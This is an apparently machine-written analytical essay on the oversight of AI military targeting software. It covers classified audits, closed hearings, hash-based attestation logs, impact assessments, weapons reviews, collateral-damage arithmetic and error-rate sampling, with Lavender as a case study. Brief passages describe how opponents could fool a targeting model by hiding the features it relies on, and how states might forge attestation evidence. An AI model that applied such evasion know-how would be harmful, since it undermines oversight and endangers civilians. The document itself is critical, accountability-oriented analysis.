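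Targeting software runs continuously, which makes it hard for a reporting law to specify when a report is due. This problem is serious but probably solvable, because software updates and strikes are distinct events. Congress could require notice when the Pentagon fields a substantially new version, or when a strike on a target that the software nominated kills civilians.

Patel is also pessimistic about voluntary transparency, which could easily turn into boilerplate. She doubts that technology companies will restrain the government while they are pushing it to adopt more AI. Deeks had listed companies among the possible checks but told the panel in September 2025 that she had become more pessimistic about them. Anthropic's later refusal to drop its limits shows that a vendor will sometimes resist, although the Pentagon's response gives other vendors a reason not to. Deeks also hopes that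 allies can use their leverage. They may have some where the United States needs their help, but the ally that dropped the bombs at Hawija knew too little to object.

Much of the basis for Patel's proposals has since disappeared. President Biden's 2024 memorandum required agencies to compile annual inventories of high-impact AI systems, and Patel wanted the agencies to publish unclassified summaries. The memorandum also required annual reports from AI oversight staff, with public versions as far as practicable. Both requirements lapsed with the memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement calls for new "reporting requirements" but does not guarantee that the reports will be public.

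Patel also suggests that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government surveillance requests in secret, could examine AI used in surveillance. Congress could require agencies to give the court the AI's error rates, since she is not confident the court would demand them on its own. This could improve some of the intelligence that feeds into target lists. But the court does not review strikes, and a family in a place like Hawija has no comparable body.

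### Why armies hide what triggers a nomination

Suppose software gives a warehouse a higher targeting score when covered trucks arrive at night and certain phones are nearby. An opponent who learns this can unload by day and leave the phones at home, or send covered trucks and phones to a clinic. At best, the military using the software wastes time on the clinic, and at worst it bombs it. Disclosing the criteria can therefore endanger the civilians oversight should protect. Disclosing the sources can do more direct harm, since an opponent who learns which conversation leaked may find and kill the informant.

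Opponents already exploit the weaknesses they know about. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting. An opponent who knew which features the model relies on could hide only those.

A milder version of the problem exists in civilian life. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers research agencies that use a language model to help score proposals. Applicants who knew the scoring criteria would write for the model instead of proposing better science, so the agency has a legitimate reason to keep the criteria secret. Applicants can still infer something about them from who wins. Similarly, an opponent can infer something about an army's targeting criteria by seeing which buildings get hit. Secrecy probably delays such inferences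 more than it prevents them, but that delay is very valuable in a war.

### Where secrecy goes further than it needs to

If information would not help an opponent hide, set up a decoy or find a source, keeping it secret needs some other justification, and avoiding embarrassment is not one. President Obama's 2009 order on classification, Executive Order 13526, prohibited officials from classifying information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment.

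Staffing figures are an easy case for disclosure. By February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. KJZZ reported that three of ten project officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. All of this comes from the Government Accountability Office review *Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers the 2021 tenets and records 378 AI uses reported by the department. These figures seem unlikely to help an opponent move even one rocket more safely, but they show Congress how thinly the Pentagon staffs its own safeguards. They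 are public largely because a Senate committee's report called for the review.

Secrecy about completed findings is harder to defend. In February 2026 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, finished a joint evaluation of how the NGA had integrated the system. The report is classified. The Department of War OIG's public entry for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists one recommendation but replaces its text with "Report is Classified". However, the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) prints a recommendation from the same evaluation, which is that the agency should write down a formal process for fielding Maven's AI, with milestones and a way to rank requests. One office withheld what the other could publish, at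 least in an unclassified form, and nothing in the published text would help anyone hide a target.

Other withheld findings are harder to judge from outside. The NGA inspector general also lists an alert about the agency's support to targeting, and even the alert's objective is classified. The Pentagon has not published its report on the strike in Minab, Iran, and three senators have asked for greater public disclosure of what investigators find, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

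Whether to keep error rates secret is harder to decide. The public summary of the Maven evaluation contains none, though Livingstone cites a figure of roughly 60 percent for Maven's identification of objects. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows which objects, which sensor and what weather, but an opponent would want those details most. An opponent who learns that the model misses launchers in snow will move them when it snows. The Pentagon could publish an overall rate with a general description of the test and give the breakdown only to cleared reviewers. The White House memorandum ordered agencies to submit standard testing methods by early October 2026, for publication "where appropriate", and these might at least show what such a rate measures.

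### Cleared auditors

The most direct solution is to give the reviewer a security clearance and keep the documents secret. The government vets an auditor, who reads the files at a secure site and writes a classified report, perhaps with a public version. The Pentagon's inspector general already has a statutory right of access to the people and materials it considers necessary for its oversight. In June 2026, the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on whether officials had acted on earlier recommendations about AI, including the one on Maven.

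A cleared auditor can establish that a log exists, that a lawyer saw the target file or that staff ignored a warning, but outsiders have to take her word for it. Her clearance does not give her an ally's consent to see its information or the skill to test a model, and she can only examine what she finds or people give her.

The Hawija committee had an official mandate but could not get the most important piece of evidence, video of the strike. Sorgdrager knew that the video existed and asked for it, but the committee was told that it had been destroyed, according to NL Times. It turned up after the committee had published its report. NL Times also reported that the former commander of the Dutch detachment had incorrectly told the committee that the video showed no severe damage to residential areas. The defence minister agreed to release one recording and showed a wider view of the destruction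 only to members of parliament.

### Closed hearings with special advocates

Unlike an auditor, a judge has to settle a dispute, and one side may not be allowed to see the evidence. British courts can use a closed material procedure, in which the government gives the secret evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded person's interests. The advocate meets the person and hears his account before reading the secret evidence, but afterwards generally needs permission to discuss the case with him. In the closed session, the advocate can argue that the evidence is weak, question witnesses and press the government to disclose more.

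Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for certain immigration cases and extended closed procedures to civil claims more widely in 2013. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case about detained terrorism suspects, that a person must still learn enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively. Since 2015 the American surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue on novel or significant legal questions, but they do not represent the person under surveillance.

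Such a hearing can show a judge that the government's evidence survived a challenge from someone with a duty to attack it, which an audit may not show. It is much weaker at catching errors that only the excluded person could explain. He may know that the covered trucks carried onions, but the advocate cannot ask him about the trucks without revealing that someone was watching them. A person who does not know he is on a target list cannot give her any account, so she could argue only from the file or against the general criteria.

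### Published summaries

Patel's best precedent for publishing secret findings is the surveillance court. Congress required the executive to review the court's significant opinions for declassification, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies followed the rules. Patel infers that the government could release more about national security AI than people usually assume. The same procedure could work for an audit of targeting software. The auditor would write a classified report, the agency would remove passages that expose sources or methods, and the auditor would publish the rest.

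A summary puts the auditor's conclusion on record, where later evidence can contradict it, but readers cannot see what the agency removed or whether the remaining text makes the agency look better than the full report does. In the Maven summary, the inspectors credit the NGA with "significant progress" in integrating and fielding the system. Their stated objective was to assess how effectively the agency had done this, so readers cannot learn from the conclusion how often Maven mistakes a bus for a launcher. They also cannot tell whether the inspectors looked into that question.

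### Cryptographic attestation

Attestation replaces some of the trust in officials with trust in hardware. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter what runs there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and colleagues, 2025) describes running safety tests inside such an environment. The auditor and the model's provider load the model, the test code and the test data. The hardware produces evidence of what ran, and the result goes into a public registry, while the model and the test data stay confidential. The paper tests a prototype on Llama-3.1, a language model from Meta. An army could in principle use this method to publish an error rate that outsiders could verify, without releasing its software or imagery.

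Bicakci extends the idea from tests to individual decisions. His design relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. Applied to the warehouse, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before operations begin, the army registers the hash of the approved model and its settings with an independent custodian.
2. When drone images arrive, the system records their hash.
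3. The processor measures which model and settings it has loaded and signs that measurement.
4. The model nominates the warehouse, and the protected environment signs a timestamped record that links the images, the model and the nomination.
5. The record goes into a log in which any later deletion or change is detectable.

An inspector could then check, without seeing the model's inner workings, that the approved version produced the nomination and that nobody edited it afterwards. She would still need access to the images to match them to their hash. The records would not match if an officer had replaced the nomination after a bad strike or the staff had run an unapproved version.

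Attestation cannot show that the nomination was right. Bicakci stresses that a poor model that runs consistently will produce verifiable but poor results. Software that relied on a ten-year-old map, for example, would still leave a perfect record of its bad nomination. The record also does not show whether the analyst thought about the output before approving it, or whether the staff used another program outside the protected environment. Systems like Maven combine several steps, and Bicakci leaves linking attestations across steps to future research.

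The hardware is a bigger worry in war than in grant funding. The method depends on the chip maker's keys, and Bicakci concedes that a state with detailed knowledge of the chips might forge the evidence. In targeting, both the opponent and the army under inspection may have that knowledge. He also prefers an independent custodian for the list of approved models, because an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest. Protected computing also takes extra time, which might not matter for a deliberate target but could for a launcher about to move.

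Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. They prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the model or the data. Researchers have produced them for selected neural networks, but Bicakci considers the computation they require prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. The hardware method is closer to practical use, and even a simple version of its log could have helped in the Hawija case. The log would have proved that a recording existed and let the committee check whether any copy that surfaced was the original, though it would not have recovered the missing video.

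## Impact assessments and legal reviews of weapons

Logs and closed hearings help a reviewer judge what a system has already done, while an impact assessment is meant to identify problems before the system is used. Armed forces have no exact equivalent. Military lawyers review a new weapon before it enters service, and targeting staff estimate the civilian harm from a planned strike. A program that nominates targets fits neither check well, because it may not count as a weapon and it influences many strikes.

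### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments complete an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They must first determine whether the rules apply. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision. A program that ranks files for an officer therefore needs an assessment, as does one that rejects applications by itself.

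The department then describes the people the decision will affect and what the system could do to their rights, health and income. It has to consider how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. It also records whom it consulted and what concerns they raised. It must consult its own lawyers. It may also consult the people affected, but the four consultation questions carry only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so it loses few points if it doesn't.

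The answers produce two totals, up to 169 points for risk and up to 77 for mitigation. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points deducts 15 percent from its risk total. A project with 90 risk points, for example, has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". If it also has 62 mitigation points, its risk total falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and it drops to Level II, but with 61 it gets no deduction and stays at Level III.

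The level determines which safeguards the department must add. Projects at Level II or above need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019) required departments to publish that review or a plain-language summary. Level I requires much less. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show that a machine-learning system used to help manage benefit claims scored 30 risk points under an earlier questionnaire and needed neither peer review nor a notice to claimants.

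Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the final version, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The main weakness is that departments score their own assessments. A June 2025 update made senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, but departments still do the scoring.

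### The European version

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment has no score. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 27*, requires a public body to describe six things before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks to those groups
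- how people will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The body sends the results to a market surveillance authority and must update them if it thinks something has changed. Consultation is optional. Under the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the body "could involve" representatives of the affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

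No public body has had to complete one of these assessments yet. The European Union moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The amended law also lets a body reuse parts of its data protection assessment, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That will save work, though it may encourage copying.

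### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. "Means" is the equipment forces use to attack, and "method" is the way they use it. A missile that other armies have had for years counts as new for a state buying it for the first time.

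The protocol leaves the procedure to each state. In the United States, lawyers from the military service acquiring the weapon usually review it. Britain gives the task to military lawyers in the Ministry of Defence, and Sweden to a delegation that includes medical and technical experts. Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, whether forces can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. They judge the weapon in its normal, expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse.

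More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but published counts have generally found only about twenty that hold regular reviews. Others may do so without announcing it. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s, although it never ratified the protocol, and Assaad and Dorsey say the duty has arguably become customary law that binds every state. No rule requires states to publish their reviews, and very few do, so an outsider usually cannot learn whether a particular weapon was reviewed or what the lawyers concluded.

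A weapons review is stricter than the Canadian questionnaire in one respect. A Canadian project at the highest impact level can still go ahead with extra safeguards, but a state cannot lawfully use a weapon that international law forbids in all circumstances. Most weapons, however, have lawful uses. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can murder someone with it, which is sensible because other rules govern the soldier's conduct. Nearly all the risk of targeting software lies in how people use it.

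### Whether targeting software counts

On a narrow reading of Article 36, a weapon is something that injures people or damages things. Software that ranks warehouses does neither, so it is no more a weapon than a map is. On a broader reading, an army adopts a new method of warfare when it lets software determine which warehouses its staff examine and how many they strike in a day. The broader reading seems better suited to a system like Maven, which does much more than display information. But states have not agreed on it, and a state that prefers the narrow reading can buy such a system without an Article 36 review. The Canadian rules avoid this problem by covering any software that supports a decision.

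Even the broader reading might not help much. Lavender and Gospel are Israeli systems that, according to press reports, nominate people and buildings for attack in Gaza. Assaad and Dorsey think that both could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. Neither system injures anyone in a way that a treaty bans, and both name specific targets. Assaad and Dorsey think the problem is how the military used the systems and how many targets they produced. A useful review would therefore need to cover questions that weapons lawyers don't normally ask, such as how often the software is wrong in a crowded city and how many nominations an analyst has to check in a shift.

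Legal review is harder when software was built for civilian customers. Assaad and Dorsey note that the developer's intended use may differ widely from the military one, which makes it unclear what the lawyers should review. If an army adopted a document search tool that is harmless in an insurance office, the review would have to cover the army's version, its data and its instructions to staff. The vendor may never have seen any of these.

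### Estimating the harm from one strike

The second military check, the collateral damage estimate, deals directly with the people near a target. The American method has five levels, and a 2009 version of the instruction that describes it is public. Applied to the warehouse, it works roughly like this:

1. Staff confirm that the warehouse is a valid target, look for protected sites such as clinics, and measure the distance to the nearest civilian building.
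2. They compare that distance with the reach of broad classes of weapon.
3. They repeat the comparison for a particular bomb.
4. They refine it by considering, for example, a delayed fuse or a wall that would absorb some of the blast.
5. If civilian buildings are still within reach, they estimate how many people the strike would kill or injure.

Staff can stop at any level that shows the bomb would not reach the surrounding buildings. At the fifth level, they multiply the affected floor area by the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet and by the share of those people the blast would hurt. Suppose the bomb would reach 6,000 square feet of housing, with two people per 1,000 square feet at night, and staff expect it to hurt half of them. The estimate is six people. If half the residents are out during the day, the estimate for a daytime strike is three, which is a good reason to wait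 until then.

The result determines who may approve the strike. American forces used to set a cut-off for expected civilian deaths, above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. The cut-off was sometimes zero, and was reportedly 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon had dropped fixed cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018, but a decision can still go up the chain of command if the estimate is high.

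The method requires staff to look at particular homes and consider using a different bomb or striking at a different hour, which no civilian questionnaire does. But its inputs can be badly wrong. Population tables do not show that three displaced families moved in last week. The standard method also leaves out secondary explosions, which did much of the damage at Hawija. AI could improve the population figure by using recent phone activity, but a network failure could then make a full building look empty. President Biden's rule on testing AI casualty estimates, which has since lapsed, addressed this kind of error.

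A collateral damage estimate also cannot replace an assessment of the targeting system. If the software has mistaken a bakery for a rocket store, staff may carefully calculate the harm to the neighbours but leave out the people working in the bakery. Each estimate covers only one strike. Fifty estimates of two deaths each may all look acceptable, and no step in the method requires anyone to add up the deaths and ask whether the software should be nominating so many targets in residential streets.

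### Can proportionality be a number?

The figure of six people is an estimate, and deciding whether hurting that many would be excessive takes judgement. The answer depends on whether the rockets are about to hit a town or are rusting in their crates. There is no common unit for comparing the military value of destroying the rockets with the harm to the people. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and refers them to common sense and good faith. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information.

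Still, numbers are useful. A commander with no estimate may imagine that the street is empty. Two officers can compare their figures and see why they differ, and an investigator can later check the estimate against the number of dead. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, also points out that the American cut-off only sent harder decisions to a more senior officer and never stated how many deaths the law allows.

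Critics worry about how these figures affect the people who use them. With a cut-off of 30, a strike with an estimate of 25 deaths can start to look routine, even if the target is one junior fighter. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to judge from the first number one sees. Staff may also stop looking for ways to reduce the estimate from 25 to 5. Proportionality applies to the harm that remains after every feasible precaution, but a cut-off can lead staff to justify 25 deaths before anyone has tried to avoid them.

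During the Vietnam War, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score how far the South Vietnamese government controlled each village. The scores looked exact but were often wrong, because they relied on subjective reports that officials sometimes manipulated. Casualty estimates can mislead in a similar way because they usually leave out displacement, trauma and the loss of a water supply. It is debatable how much of this harm the law requires a commander to weigh, but the law plainly requires him to consider damage to civilian property as well as deaths.

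A numerical limit can also come to be treated as an allowance. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant whom Lavender had marked. The military replied that its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike. If the report is right, the number replaced much of the judgement that the law requires from a commander.

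AI makes the dispute more urgent. The legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll argue that earlier military technology left the legal decision to people, whereas decision-support software becomes part of the reasoning. They probably understate how much older calculation methods already shaped decisions, but software that gives a commander an estimate of six does differ from software that combines that estimate with the target's importance and recommends a strike. A commander who sees only the recommendation may not know that there was anything to weigh, whereas one who sees the estimate can still refuse because the rockets are old.

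### An unknown battlefield

A benefits agency knows roughly who will apply next year, but an army that buys targeting software in peacetime may not know which city it will fight in, whether the residents will have fled, or whether the enemy will wear uniforms. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to assemble data that captures every aspect of a battlefield, and they do not think simulations can fully replicate one.

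The Canadian questionnaire would handle this uncertainty badly. The Government of Canada says departments must select the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it treats an unknown risk as a low one. An army could honestly answer "unknown" to much of the questionnaire and still receive a low risk score.

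The weights are also wrong for lethal decisions. The questions about impact and the type of decision account for 60 of the 169 risk points. A system with the maximum on both and no other points would score 36 percent, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Real targeting software would also get points for its data and its algorithm, so it would probably score higher. But an army should not copy a scale on which good data management can offset the likelihood of killing the wrong person.

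Consultation is harder still. A Canadian department can telephone a claimants' group, but an army cannot ask the people who live beside the warehouse without warning the enemy, and years before a war it doesn't know who they will be. It could instead consult people who know similar places, such as refugees, aid workers, water engineers and survivors of earlier strikes. They might explain that traders move food at night in covered trucks to avoid the heat, a pattern that a model trained on military convoys could easily misclassify. They can't consent on behalf of the people at risk, but they could correct the designers' assumptions without learning of any target.

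### A test of the Pentagon's purchasing rules

The military could instead do some of the work of an impact assessment while it is buying the software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, includes guidance for program offices on what to do about AI. They used Policy Scenario Analysis, in which an analyst applies written policy to an imagined case to find weaknesses before a real program runs into them.

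The study's hypothetical program, "Targeting AI", combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front, where connections are poor. The study took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps for comparison, so any gap that appeared only for the targeting program would point to a problem with AI rather than with the procedure in general. The study drew on about twenty policy documents and looked only at the planning phase.

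They coded the guidance on each of five concerns. "Explicit" meant the policy contained a direct requirement, role or trigger that a program office could act on. "Partial" meant relevant guidance existed but was too vague to apply consistently. "Absent" meant there was no meaningful guidance.

| Concern | Coding for Targeting AI | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that an office could miss |
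| Data and data rights | Partial | Where training data came from, how good the labels are, which version is in use |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record that links each release to its data, settings and model |
| Management after fielding | Partial | When declining performance requires retraining or fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or checkpoint to confirm that operators can override the system |

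The existing guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, because its users can check a route against known fuel and weather figures. The gaps in that guidance could matter a great deal for the targeting program. Lugo and Davis warn that without a record for each release, the program office may be unable to tell whether a mistaken strike was caused by a software exploit, poisoned training data, a compromised model or a faulty component from a supplier. It may also be unable to return to a version that worked.

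They recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway. Programs on this track would have to document their training data, define in advance what triggers retraining or a rollback, and plan for human oversight before development begins. This would move AI requirements out of scattered guidance and into the documents that officials must approve before a program continues.

The study is useful, but one analyst did all the coding, so it is unknown whether a second would have agreed, and the study presents its results as structured judgements. It involved no real program. The policy documents date from November 2025 or earlier, so they predate the Pentagon's AI strategy and its waiver board. They also do not include Directive 3000.09 or the Pentagon's rules on legal reviews of weapons, which might fill some of the gaps in human oversight.

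The coding probably overstates the guidance on monitoring a system after purchase, because Lugo and Davis take much of it from the budget office's memorandum M-25-22. Like M-25-21, that memorandum excludes national security systems, which would almost certainly include a real targeting program. Without it, the Pentagon has even less guidance on what to do when a fielded model gets worse.

### Reviews that continue after fielding

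Targeting software may change within a month of its legal review, whereas a rifle stays much the same for ten years. If engineers retrain the warehouse model and connect it to a new feed of phone locations, it may find more rocket stores, but it may also start nominating markets as targets, because many phones gather there too. Lugo and Davis warn of "procedural flattening", in which a program office treats such a change as an ordinary software update and skips the tests the change needs.

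Assaad and Dorsey therefore argue for reviews throughout a system's life. Lawyers would identify the legal requirements during planning, and designers would ensure from the outset that people can examine the system's reasoning. Testing would continue after deployment. Armies would demand proof of compliance from companies before buying anything. Assaad and Dorsey consider models whose reasoning nobody can examine ill-suited to military decisions, a condition that would exclude much of the best image recognition available.

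Vendors may update software every week, and many armed forces have only a few lawyers who know this area. If every update required a full review, the lawyers would soon be signing forms without reading them, or urgent security fixes would wait for weeks. Sorting changes by what they could affect would help. An update that doesn't change the results on a fixed set of test images might need only a log entry. A retrained model, a new sensor or a move from desert to city would need new tests and a lawyer's opinion. A new function, such as Maven's move from video analysis to targeting, would need another full review.

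The army should write down these triggers for a new review before it fields the system, when there is less pressure to call a change minor because nobody depends on it yet. Some triggers should cover changes outside the code, because an unchanged program can become more dangerous as people flee, return and shelter in new places, or as an opponent starts placing launchers beside schools. Staff could also compare each collateral damage estimate with the strike's results and reopen the review if deaths repeatedly exceed the estimates, but this requires someone to investigate who died.

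## Auditing a targeting system for errors

To measure a targeting system's error rate, an auditor has to count its mistakes and divide by the number of cases. Both steps were possible in Michigan, where reviewers had a list of 62,784 fraud findings, a legal definition of fraud and a file on each claimant. An army may have a list of the system's nominations, but a clear definition of a valid target and reliable files on each nomination are harder to obtain.

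### What an error rate requires

A system that nominates people for attack should nominate only those whom international humanitarian law (IHL) allows an army to attack. That excludes a clerk in an armed group's ministry, but lawyers disagree about some people, such as a man who cooks for the group's rocket unit. The auditor does not have to settle that disagreement, but she has to write down her definition of a lawful target before she opens any files, because otherwise she can count every doubtful case as a correct nomination.

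An auditor needs a random sample of everything the system nominated. A sample of strikes would leave out the nominations that analysts rejected, and a sample of complaints would consist mostly of errors. For each case, the auditor also needs ground truth from a source the system did not use, because an analyst who checks a phone-based nomination against the same phone records will tend to repeat the system's mistakes.

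An auditor can learn from the logs what data the system had at the time of a decision, what score it produced and what threshold applied. The model also has to stay the same while she samples decisions. If engineers retrain it halfway through, her estimated error rate is an average across two versions and may be wrong for both.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to other types. Likewise, an error rate measured for one type does not always apply to another.

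### A worked example

Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Software scores every adult, correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are hypothetical.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 960,300 | 963,300 |
| All adults | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

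About 26 percent of the people the software flags are civilians, although it wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred. Civilians outnumber fighters by 32 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces many wrong flags.

An army should ask what share of the people flagged are civilians, which is also the figure closest to Michigan's reversal rates. Overall accuracy is less useful because most adults are civilians. A vendor could truthfully call this system 98.7 percent accurate, because it classified 987,300 of the million adults correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 97 percent accurate. To reduce the civilian share of those flagged to 10 percent without missing more fighters, the engineers would have to cut the rate at which the system wrongly flags civilians from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

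### What 384 cases can establish

An auditor can estimate the civilian share of the 36,700 names by checking a random sample. The usual formula for the sample size is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m², where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. For an error rate of 10 percent and a margin of 3 percentage points, it gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or about 384 cases. If 38 of the 384 are wrong, the auditor can report an error rate of roughly 7 to 13 percent. The same sample size would be nearly as precise for a list ten times as long, but a margin of 1 point would take about 3,460 cases.

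Missed fighters are harder to count. The 963,300 adults the software did not flag include 3,000 fighters, so a random sample of 384 of these adults would contain about one fighter.

The formula also works only if the reviewers recognise every mistake. A random sample of 384 flagged people from the example would contain about 101 civilians. If the reviewers used the same intelligence as the software and recognised only 38 of those civilians, they would report an error rate of 10 percent, give or take 3 points, when the real rate was 26 percent. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

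Even a correct result can go out of date within days. The table below shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the same illustrative city.

| Situation | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| The army lowers the threshold, so the software catches 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 3% of others | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |
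| Only 10,000 of the million adults are fighters | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| The data get worse, so the software catches 80% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of others | 24,000 | 19,400 | 45% |

Lowering the threshold adds 20,900 names to the list, and 93 percent of them are civilians. In the third row, the software works as well as before. An auditor who measured the original list would not know about these changes unless someone told her or she sampled again.

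Moving a system to a new region can have a similar effect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe modern AI as brittle, meaning that its performance often drops quickly outside its training data, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. They add that repeated tuning can fit a system too closely to the place where engineers test it. A model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may therefore do badly in the tropics despite good test results.

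### The Lavender sample

The only publicly described check of this kind on a targeting system concerns Lavender, the Israeli software that reportedly rates people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, describes the check, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, they said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and concluded that it had been right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the software had chosen each person.

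In some ways this was a reasonable test. People checked a random sample before the army relied on the lists. Sampling error was probably a minor problem, since the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points if "several hundred" means 300 and about 2.6 if it means 500.

A bigger problem is that +972 Magazine's account leaves unclear what counted as an error. It describes the 90 percent figure in one place as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and in another treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. These tests differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and a civil servant can be affiliated with it without being a lawful target. One officer asked whether a person who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, counted as an operative. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the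 Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

The 10 percent also covers only part of what could go wrong. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that most of the mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A reviewer who confirmed that the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas could miss this. Sometimes the target was not in the house the army bombed. The deaths of relatives beside a correctly identified militant did not count as errors, because the sample tested the software's choice of targets and not the effects of a strike.

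According to B., the army later attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence workers. He said the number of people marked peaked at 37,000. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish broadcaster's summary of a later +972 essay, converts the 10 percent into about 3,700 people. This assumes the original rate held for the whole list at its longest, which is doubtful if the officers are right about the threshold.

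One officer said that under the protocol, staff who were unsure about a particular person could go ahead because the machine was "statistically" fine. This misuses the error rate, which describes the list as a whole. IHL requires attackers to verify each target, so an error rate of 10 percent is a reason to look for the people wrongly listed.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the account. In a reply to the *Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) maintains that the database is "regularly updated and its data verified" and is not a list of people forces may attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised officer must approve the identification,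 and a commander decides on the strike. The IDF also credits such tools with reducing the risk of errors, but it gives no error rate for Lavender and does not mention the sample.

Part of this dispute is about what Lavender is. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. His description is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the IDF uses predictive software, although he was talking about a system from the 2021 fighting and did not name Lavender. He also emphasised, as the IDF does now, that people make the final decisions. Even if Lavender is only a database, someone still has to check how many of its entries are wrong.

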